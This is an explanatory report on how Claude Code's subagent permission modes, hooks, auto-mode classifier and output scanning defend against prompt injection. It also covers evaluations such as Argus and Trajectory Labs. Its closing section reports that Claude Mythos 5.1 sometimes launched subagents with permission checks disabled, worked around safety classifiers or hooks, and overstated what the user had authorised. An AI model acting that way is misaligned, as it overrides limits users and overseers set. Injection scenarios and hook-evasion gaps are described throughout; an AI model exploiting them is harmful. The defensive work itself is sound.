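A subagent definition can also set a permission mode, but the main conversation's mode determines whether that setting takes effect. The table combines the subagent rules with the mode descriptions in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as of September 2026.

| Main conversation's mode | What runs without asking | Mode the subagent gets |
|---|---|---|
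| Manual | Reading | The one in its definition, with two exceptions |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance | The one in its definition, with the same exceptions |
| Plan | Reading, and sometimes commands that a second model approves | Plan |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands | Accept edits |
| Auto | Everything, with checks by a second model | Auto |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Bypass permissions |

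The exceptions stop a subagent from getting more freedom than the user chose. Since version 2.1.267, it can't enter bypass mode unless the main conversation is in that mode. It also can't enter auto mode where that mode is unavailable.

A stricter permission mode has no similar protection. If a developer sets a web-reading subagent to manual mode and the user works in accept-edits mode, the subagent can edit project files without asking. Such overrides are likely to be common, because in September 2026 auto mode was the built-in starting mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, and under auto mode Claude Code ignores the mode in a subagent's definition. Tool lists and deny rules still apply, so they are a better way to restrict a subagent.

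Bypass mode is the most dangerous permission mode for a subagent to inherit. Anthropic warns that a subagent may have a different system prompt and "less constrained behavior" than the main agent, yet it gets the same full access. A few actions still need approval in every mode, such as deleting a directory that Claude Code recognises as critical.

According to Anthropic, in applications built on Claude Code, the harness checks a tool call against hooks first, then deny rules, rules that require asking first, the permission mode, and rules that allow the action. If none of these determines whether the call can run, the application or its user decides. A hook's refusal holds even in bypass mode, but a deny rule can still block a call that a hook has approved.

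### Why another agent cannot approve an action

When a background subagent needs permission, the permission request appears in the user's main session along with the subagent's name. Some answers last beyond the single action and apply to the whole session. If the employee lets one freezer researcher contact a website for the rest of the session, the main agent and the other subagents can contact it too.

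Subagents have not always inherited their parent's permissions. cc-safe-setup's *How to Fix Subagent Permission Issues in Claude Code* (2026), a third-party guide from April, reported that in version 2.1.111 and later, subagents asked again for permissions that the user had already given the parent, or failed without asking. This is more a nuisance than a danger, although it may encourage users to approve far more in advance than a task needs.

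Only the user or the permission system can approve a pending action. A message from another agent never counts as approval, even if it comes from the parent, and it can't change a subagent's permission settings or configuration. Without this rule, an injection would only have to cause one agent to write that the user had agreed. The parent could then repeat the claim without knowing it was false, and the next agent couldn't check it.

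The rule does not stop a parent from misdirecting a subagent. Anthropic has subagents treat messages from the agent that launched them as normal instructions and carry them out within their own permissions. A hijacked parent can therefore use every permission its subagent already has.

A related rule addresses the problem Summer Yue had with her inbox. If the user stops a subagent, Claude can't restart it by sending it a message. The harness rejects the message and notifies Claude that the user cancelled the subagent. The user can lift this block by typing to the subagent directly.

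### Depth and number

Subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three levels below the main conversation. At the lowest level, the harness removes the tool for starting subagents. Forks at that level keep the tool, but it returns an error. A developer can also leave the tool out of a subagent's definition, which makes sense for any subagent that reads untrusted content.

Since version 2.1.217, Claude Code refuses to start another subagent when a session already has 20 running. OpenClaw's default limits would in principle allow 3,905 at once. Resumed subagents and forks started by the user can take Claude Code's count past 20, and a high-effort setting called ultracode removes the limit. Claude Code also doesn't cap the total number of subagents over a session. The limits slow down a runaway process, but an attacker needs only one subagent with the right tools.

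### Hooks inside subagents

Hooks from the user's settings, the project's settings, an organisation's administrators or a plugin (an add-on package) also run inside subagents, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. Before a subagent uses a tool, the harness runs the same scripts as for the main agent. It also tells each script which subagent made the request, so one script can allow the main agent to send email and block all subagents from doing so.

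A subagent's definition can include its own hooks, which run only while that subagent is active. They are useful for rules that would be too strict for the whole session, such as a ban on changing a database.

Hooks can also run when a subagent starts or finishes, but a start hook can't prevent the subagent from running. To block a subagent, a developer has to deny it by name or check the tool call that starts it. In Cursor, another coding tool, a start hook is supposed to be able to refuse the subagent, but a reply to cy_c in *subagentStart Hook Deny Is Not Enforced* confirmed a bug that made Cursor ignore the refusal.

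### A database subagent with two protections

Anthropic illustrates hooks with a subagent that answers questions from a database and must never change it. The subagent's only tool is the command line, so the tool list can't allow reads while blocking writes. Two other protections are meant to do that.

The system prompt tells the subagent that it has read-only access and should explain that it can't insert or delete data if someone asks it to. As a second protection, a hook runs a short script before every command. The script checks for SQL keywords used to change a database, such as INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE. If it finds one, it exits with code 2, which makes the harness block the command and show the subagent a message explaining why.

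Suppose the user asks for last month's sales, and a customer comment in the database contains an injected instruction to delete some records. The system prompt may be enough to make the subagent ignore it. If it isn't, the subagent writes a DELETE command, the script finds the word and the harness blocks the command. The script works the same way whether the instruction came from the user, the parent or the comment, and whether the subagent has processed 200 tokens or 200,000. A prompt's influence can weaken as the context grows.

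The prompt is still useful because it lets the subagent explain itself or suggest another way, and it covers intentions that a word search can't recognise. The script allows any command without a listed word, although its message says that only SELECT queries, which read data, are allowed. Anthropic gives two versions of the script, one with seven words and one with nine, which shows how easily such a list can miss something. The script can also block harmless work, such as a search for customer comments that contain the word "delete".

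The script doesn't check the many things the command line can do besides query a database. Commands that pass it still go through the normal permission checks, but those protect less the looser the session's permissions are. A read-only database account would protect the data better, because the database would refuse any change however the command was written. Zheng and colleagues also got their best results from checks inside the database.

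### Hooks that fail without blocking

Claude Code carries on without a hook's protection in several situations, most importantly when the hook's script fails. Only exit code 2 reliably blocks an action. Most programs report errors with exit code 1, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code then lets the action go ahead unless the script has also printed a valid decision. The action also goes ahead if the script is missing, isn't marked as executable or takes too long. The user may see a notice, but only after the command has run.

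Since version 2.1.295, a developer can set `onFailure` to `block`, which turns these failures into refusals. The database example doesn't use this setting, so if someone mistypes the path to its script, every command goes through.

Even that setting wouldn't catch every fault. The example script uses jq, a small program, to extract the command from the harness's input. If jq isn't installed, the script finds an empty command and exits with code 0, which means success, so the harness detects no problem. A script meant as a security check should refuse when it can't read its input.

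Claude Code also won't run hooks from a project's subagent definitions until the user has confirmed that they trust the project's folder. Hooks run programs on the user's computer, so this protects people who download a stranger's code. But if the user hasn't confirmed, the subagent still starts without its hooks, and an error appears in the debug log. The database subagent would then have only its system prompt to stop it from writing.

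Automated runs are especially exposed because starting Claude Code from a script doesn't count as confirming trust for these hooks. It does count for hooks in the project's settings file, so that file is a better place for an important check. Hooks in a user's personal subagent definitions don't need the confirmation.

Distributing a subagent through a plugin causes a similar loss. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores three fields in a plugin's subagent definitions: hooks, the permission mode and connections to MCP services. This stops a plugin from giving its subagents extra access, but it also removes protective hooks. If a company distributed the database subagent as a plugin, only the instructions and the tool list would take effect. The company would have to put the hook in the plugin's general hook file, where it applies to every agent in the session, and have the script check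 which subagent triggered it.

Developers can filter which commands trigger some hooks. Anthropic calls this filter "best-effort" and recommends permission rules for anything that must always be refused. An organisation can best protect a hook by putting it in the administrators' settings, since users can't switch off hooks set there.

### Reports that subagents escaped their hooks

At least one developer has found that hooks installed for a single project did not reach subagents. patronum's *Security Considerations*, a page online in April 2026, describes a plugin that uses hooks to keep Claude Code away from passwords and login keys. It warns that subagents inherit only the settings in the user's home folder. If the plugin were installed for just one project, the main agent would be protected, but a subagent could read the same secrets. The log would show no violation because the hooks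 would not have run.

The undated Thinking Through Code blog post *Your Claude Code Hooks Don't Protect Your Subagents* describes the same experience. Its writer had subagents run commands, write files and use version control, then found that every counter in the compliance log was at zero.

Anthropic's current documentation contradicts both accounts. It states that hooks from settings files, administrators and plugins all apply inside subagents, and it doesn't limit this to a particular folder. Anthropic may have fixed a bug since April. But patronum points out that the documentation already implied at the time that hooks ran in subagents, and patronum's tests showed otherwise. The documentation alone therefore can't establish how a given version behaves.

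Anthropic suggests testing the hook by asking the database subagent to run an UPDATE and checking that the harness blocks it. An operator can test any hook this way after installing it and after each update, as long as the test goes through a subagent. A test in the main conversation would have passed on the installations that patronum describes.

### Enforcement in the operating system

Permission rules and hooks check a tool call before it runs, so they can't always detect everything the call will do. In Anthropic's example of a rule that protects a folder of secrets, Claude Code can block its own file tools and recognisable commands that write there. If Claude runs a script that opens the files itself, the rule can't stop it, so the operating system has to block the access.

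Claude Code has a sandbox that limits what commands can reach. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the University of Vermont's guidance for staff, says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

A sandbox's limits are normally fixed in advance. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that derives the limits from the user's request instead. Argus works in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, so a system running there can observe what an agent's commands actually do.

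Argus first identifies what the user asked for. It reads the agent's requests to its language model, but accepts text as the user's only if the kernel detected it arriving through a channel such as the keyboard or the command line. A model then lists the files and websites that the user's request names, and what the user wants done with each. Ordinary software discards anything on this list that doesn't appear word for word in the request.

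Most of the agent's work then proceeds normally, including changes inside its working folder. Argus pauses an operation that could send data out or change files outside that folder, unless the user's request or the administrator's settings cover it. If simple matching can't justify the operation, a second model (GPT-4.1-mini in the tests) checks it against the request. The operation proceeds only if that model is at least 70% confident that it fits. Otherwise, Argus stops only the command that attempted the operation. The agent sees that the command failed and can try another approach, up to ten times before Argus ends the session.

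Argus also tracks sensitive data. If one command reads a login key and another tries to upload it, Argus requires stronger justification for the upload, even to a website the administrator has approved.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with an agent that runs real commands. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of five attempts, which is a demanding standard.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | With Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
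|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The attack columns cover 111 attacks and exclude 15 others that tried and failed to switch Argus off. The paper's headline rate of 38.9% for GPT-5.1 with Argus includes those 15, but the rate without a defence does not, so the table uses the paper's detailed results to compare the same attacks in both cases.

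The agents completed at least 96.8% of their tasks with Argus, and no model's completion rate fell by more than 1.6 percentage points. CaMeL did clearly worse on the same benchmark, where GPT-5.1 completed 77.0% of its tasks with it.

Argus stopped most attacks that ran a suspicious program or stole login keys, because these look unusual at the kernel level. Attacks through web pages were much harder to stop, because they used the same file reads and web requests as the real task. They still succeeded in 53% of cases with GPT-5.1, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80% with GLM-5.2. With GLM-5.2, Argus also raised false alarms on all five harmless web tasks. A research subagent does this kind of web work, so the web results are more relevant to the freezer example.

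Kashyap and colleagues also report that Argus stopped slightly more attacks than CaMeL, 61.1% against 54.8%. The difference is eight attacks out of 126, and each figure comes from a single model, so it may be chance. CaMeL's low score is surprising because almost no attacks succeeded against it on AgentDojo. The score may be low partly because 15 of the attacks were in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. The comparison is better evidence about usefulness than about which system is safer.

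Argus has not been tested with subagents, but it would not accept a delegation message as the user's request, because a model wrote the message. An injection that caused the parent agent to ask for something new would therefore gain no new permissions. Claude Code similarly does not treat another agent's message as approval.

Argus is designed for work that happens in one program and the programs it starts, so it can't follow an attack between agents that run separately. Subagents that share one program would also share one set of permissions, so a subagent that reads the web could do whatever the user's request allows the main agent to do. Argus also checks network connections mainly by destination. If the employee's agent sends email through an outside service, Argus can detect the connection to that service but has no rule about the recipient, so the employee's rule would still need a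 hook.

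## Automatic checks on delegation and reports: Claude Code's auto mode and output scanning

Hooks and deny rules block actions that someone has forbidden in advance. For most other risky actions, Claude Code used to ask the user for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In auto mode, a second model makes most of these decisions. It also reviews work when a parent agent delegates it and when a subagent returns it. A separate feature, output scanning, marks certain kinds of text in a subagent's report before the parent reads it.

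### Approval fatigue

People who approve dozens of prompts a day tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's August post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them but only 3% of permission requests. This gap is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, since most permission requests concern harmless commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips the prompts altogether.

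Subagents probably make the problem worse, because several can ask for permission in the same session, each about pages and files the user hasn't seen.

Auto mode launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Since version 2.1.283, it has been the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan.

### A probe for incoming text and a classifier for actions

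The first part of auto mode is a *probe* that scans tool results, such as web pages, files and command output, before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

The second part is a *classifier*, a separate model that judges proposed actions before they run. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and is now Sonnet 5 by default. Actions that the user's permission rules already decide usually skip the classifier, and the harness normally lets the agent read files and edit files in its working folder without review. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands that can change things, calls to outside services and requests to start a subagent. While auto mode is on, the harness suspends any permission rule broad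 enough to let the agent run arbitrary code or start subagents without this review.

The classifier has a list of things to block, such as sending sensitive data outside or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It then checks whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised the action. It is supposed to interpret authorisation narrowly, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

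Anthropic divided the classifier's work into two stages to save time and money. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer and is biased towards blocking. If that answer is to block, the model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the harness blocks the action only if the second answer is also to block.

### What the classifier doesn't see

The original classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed all tool results and all of the agent's prose, including its reasoning.

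The agent's prose is withheld from the classifier to keep the agent from talking it into approving an action. An agent might write that the user had implicitly agreed to a deletion, or that a file was certainly its own. Without these arguments, the classifier has to judge the action itself, so it can block a harmful one even if the agent's reasoning conceals its purpose.

The classifier isn't shown tool results because they are the main route for injections. Suppose a file tells the agent to post the user's passwords to a website, and the agent tries to do it. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this. An attacker would have to get past the probe, steer the agent, and have it produce an action that looks safe and authorised to the classifier, which hasn't read the injection.

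The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a value came from. If the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. CaMeL's labels record this kind of information. Auto mode sometimes blocks the action when this information is missing. Anthropic's current documentation lists the example of a forced deletion whose target is a variable that the conversation never defines, since the classifier can't determine what the command would delete.

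Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It performed worse on overreaching actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The current classifier also receives the CLAUDE.md files, but not read-only lookups such as file searches. Developers can use a hook to attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read. Anthropic describes these limits for requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of the main model's requests instead.

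### One delegated task, from start to return

Suppose the employee is using auto mode and asks about freezer warranties. The classifier evaluates the delegation message before the first subagent starts. If an injection has already caused the parent agent to ask the subagent to email the customer list to a supplier, the classifier can block the delegation.

Delegation is the best time to catch such a request, because the classifier can still compare it with what the employee wrote. Inside the subagent, the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any action it includes looks authorised.

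Anthropic described the delegation check in its original engineering post, but many users may not have had the check until later. According to documentation from September, Claude Code began evaluating the task description in version 2.1.178, and earlier versions checked only the subagent's actions and its return. Since version 2.1.222, the classifier has also reviewed messages that Claude sends to a running agent.

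While the subagent works, the probe scans the supplier pages it opens, and the classifier checks its actions against the parent session's rules. If a page leads the subagent to try to email private data, the classifier can block the email. The subagent then receives a reason and can try a safer approach. Claude Code refuses an action if the server is responsible for reviewing it but returns no verdict, whereas a failing hook usually lets the action through.

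The employee's rule against outside email is less reliably protected. The classifier treats a limit stated in conversation as a reason to block, even if its default rules would allow the action, and the agent can't decide for itself that the limit no longer applies. But the classifier rereads the limit from the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it, so the agent and the classifier can lose the rule at the same time. Putting the rule in a CLAUDE.md file should help, because the classifier reads those files too, but Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

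When the subagent finishes, the classifier checks whether an injection compromised it while it ran. The original version reviewed the subagent's full action history. Anthropic now says the classifier reviews both the subagent's work and its final report before the parent reads the report. This review can reveal actions that the report omits, such as the deletions that parent agents overlooked in TrustFork.

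The return check can't block a report. If the classifier finds a problem, the harness delivers the report with a security warning above it. The harness also adds a warning if a separate safety system refuses the review, or a note to verify the work if the classifier is unavailable. This preserves useful results after a false alarm, but the parent agent has to decide what to trust, and parents in Wang and Mannby's tests sometimes repeated a forged answer despite a warning in the report. The check also runs too late to prevent any harmful action by the subagent.

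| Check | Original engineering post | Current documentation | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming tool results | The probe adds a warning | The probe flags suspicious content | No |
| Delegation | The classifier can refuse the task | The same | Yes |
| Each reviewed action | The classifier can refuse the action | The same, with many more rules | Yes |
| Return | Review of the actions, with a warning | Review of the work and the report, with a warning | No |

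Auto mode has become more lenient about repeated blocks in unattended runs. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. In the original design, an unattended run ended at that point, to stop an agent that kept attempting forbidden actions. Now Claude keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. False alarms are less likely to end a long job, but a hijacked agent gets more attempts.

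### Marking suspicious text in reports

According to Anthropic, output scanning looks for two kinds of text in a subagent's final report. The first is text that imitates Claude Code's own output, such as the tags it uses for reminders to the model or a line that seems to begin a new user or assistant turn. The scan inserts a backslash into this text so that the parent reads it as ordinary text. The second is any mention of permission settings, such as the one that turns on bypass mode. The scan leaves these mentions unchanged but adds a line above the report stating that it matched a suspicious pattern. The scan also adds this line when a report imitates the reminder tags.

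Claude Code also puts a header above a report returned as a subagent's result. The header identifies the text as the subagent's output and states that any instructions or claims of approval in it don't carry the user's authority. A background subagent's report arrives in a notification that Claude Code marks as an automated event, so the parent shouldn't mistake it for a message from the user.

These markings make some forms of control-flow hijacking harder, because text in a file is less likely to be mistaken for information from the system. But the false error messages that Triedman and colleagues used only had to look like an obstacle with a plausible remedy, and the scan isn't designed to detect such messages.

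Anthropic says the scan never removes or rewords anything and doesn't judge whether content is malicious. A subagent that had innocently researched Claude Code's permission settings would trigger the warning line, but a report with a false warranty length would not. If the parent acts on a report, any resulting tool call still goes through the usual permission checks. Anthropic presents the scan as a supplement to limiting what a subagent can reach.

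### How often the classifier misses a dangerous action

Nearly all the published evidence about auto mode comes from Anthropic or firms working with it. The first results, in the engineering post, come from three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, 52 real cases in which Claude did more than the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
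|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable, but at a price. If the first stage misses a share $m_1$ of dangerous actions and the second stage wrongly clears a share $c$ of those that the first stage caught, the total share missed is

$$m = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,c$$

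For the real overreaching actions, $m_1 = 6.6\%$ and $m = 17\%$, so $c$ is about 11%. The second stage corrects about 95% of false alarms, but it lets through about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the first stage caught.

The 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number" is imprecise. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new cases.

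In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. This mistake is a particular concern for subagents, whose instructions look like the user's even though a parent agent wrote them. The current documentation sets a stricter standard for approval, requiring the user to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

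### A comparison with 1,053 human reviewers

In the August post, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

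The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused. The share of dangerous commands that the testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

This is good evidence that routine clicking gives little protection. It is weaker evidence about careful developers, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The commands were also meant to look dangerous, which probably helped the classifier, but it still missed 11% of them. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

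Data from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

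Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never had, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

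### Tests with prompt injections

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run the injection evaluation, which tested 72 scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available in July 2026. A successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with Codex's own automatic review.

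The result shows that these Claude models are hard to attack, but it doesn't show much about what auto mode adds. Without its safeguards, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in only 0.09% of attempts on average. If that average covers the same three models, there were only two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts for auto mode to prevent.

Zero successes also don't rule out future ones. The 720 attempts repeat 72 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be consistent with up to about 4% of similar scenarios working. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than the models and safeguards under test. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a security researcher demonstrated in August 2026 that auto mode could still be attacked successfully, and Anthropic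 replied that auto mode is a best-effort safeguard and not a security guarantee.

Anthropic also reports strong resistance to injection in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In the Opus 5 card, it reports that injection resistance improved more than any other part of its agent safety tests. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes a further improvement in the card for those later models.

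Anthropic reports that on another Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first try and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A subagent that reads hundreds of untrusted pages gives attackers many chances, though most of those pages won't contain an attack tailored to its model.

### No separate figures for subagents

None of these results measures the checks at delegation and return separately. The 52 overreaching actions, the tester study and the Trajectory Labs evaluation have no published breakdown for subagents. One Anthropic system card groups injection tests under external red-teaming, a live bug bounty, coding, computer use and browser use, with no category for subagents. It is therefore unknown how often the classifier detects a harmful delegation message, how often the return check detects a compromised subagent, or what parent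 agents do after a warning. A test could compromise subagents at a known rate and count each outcome. TrustFork ran a similar test without these checks.

Some evidence suggests that agents occasionally use delegation to bypass controls even without an attacker. While monitoring its own use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model started subagents with permission checks disabled. In others, it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Auto mode's current default rules block the agent from launching another autonomous agent with approvals or the sandbox turned off.
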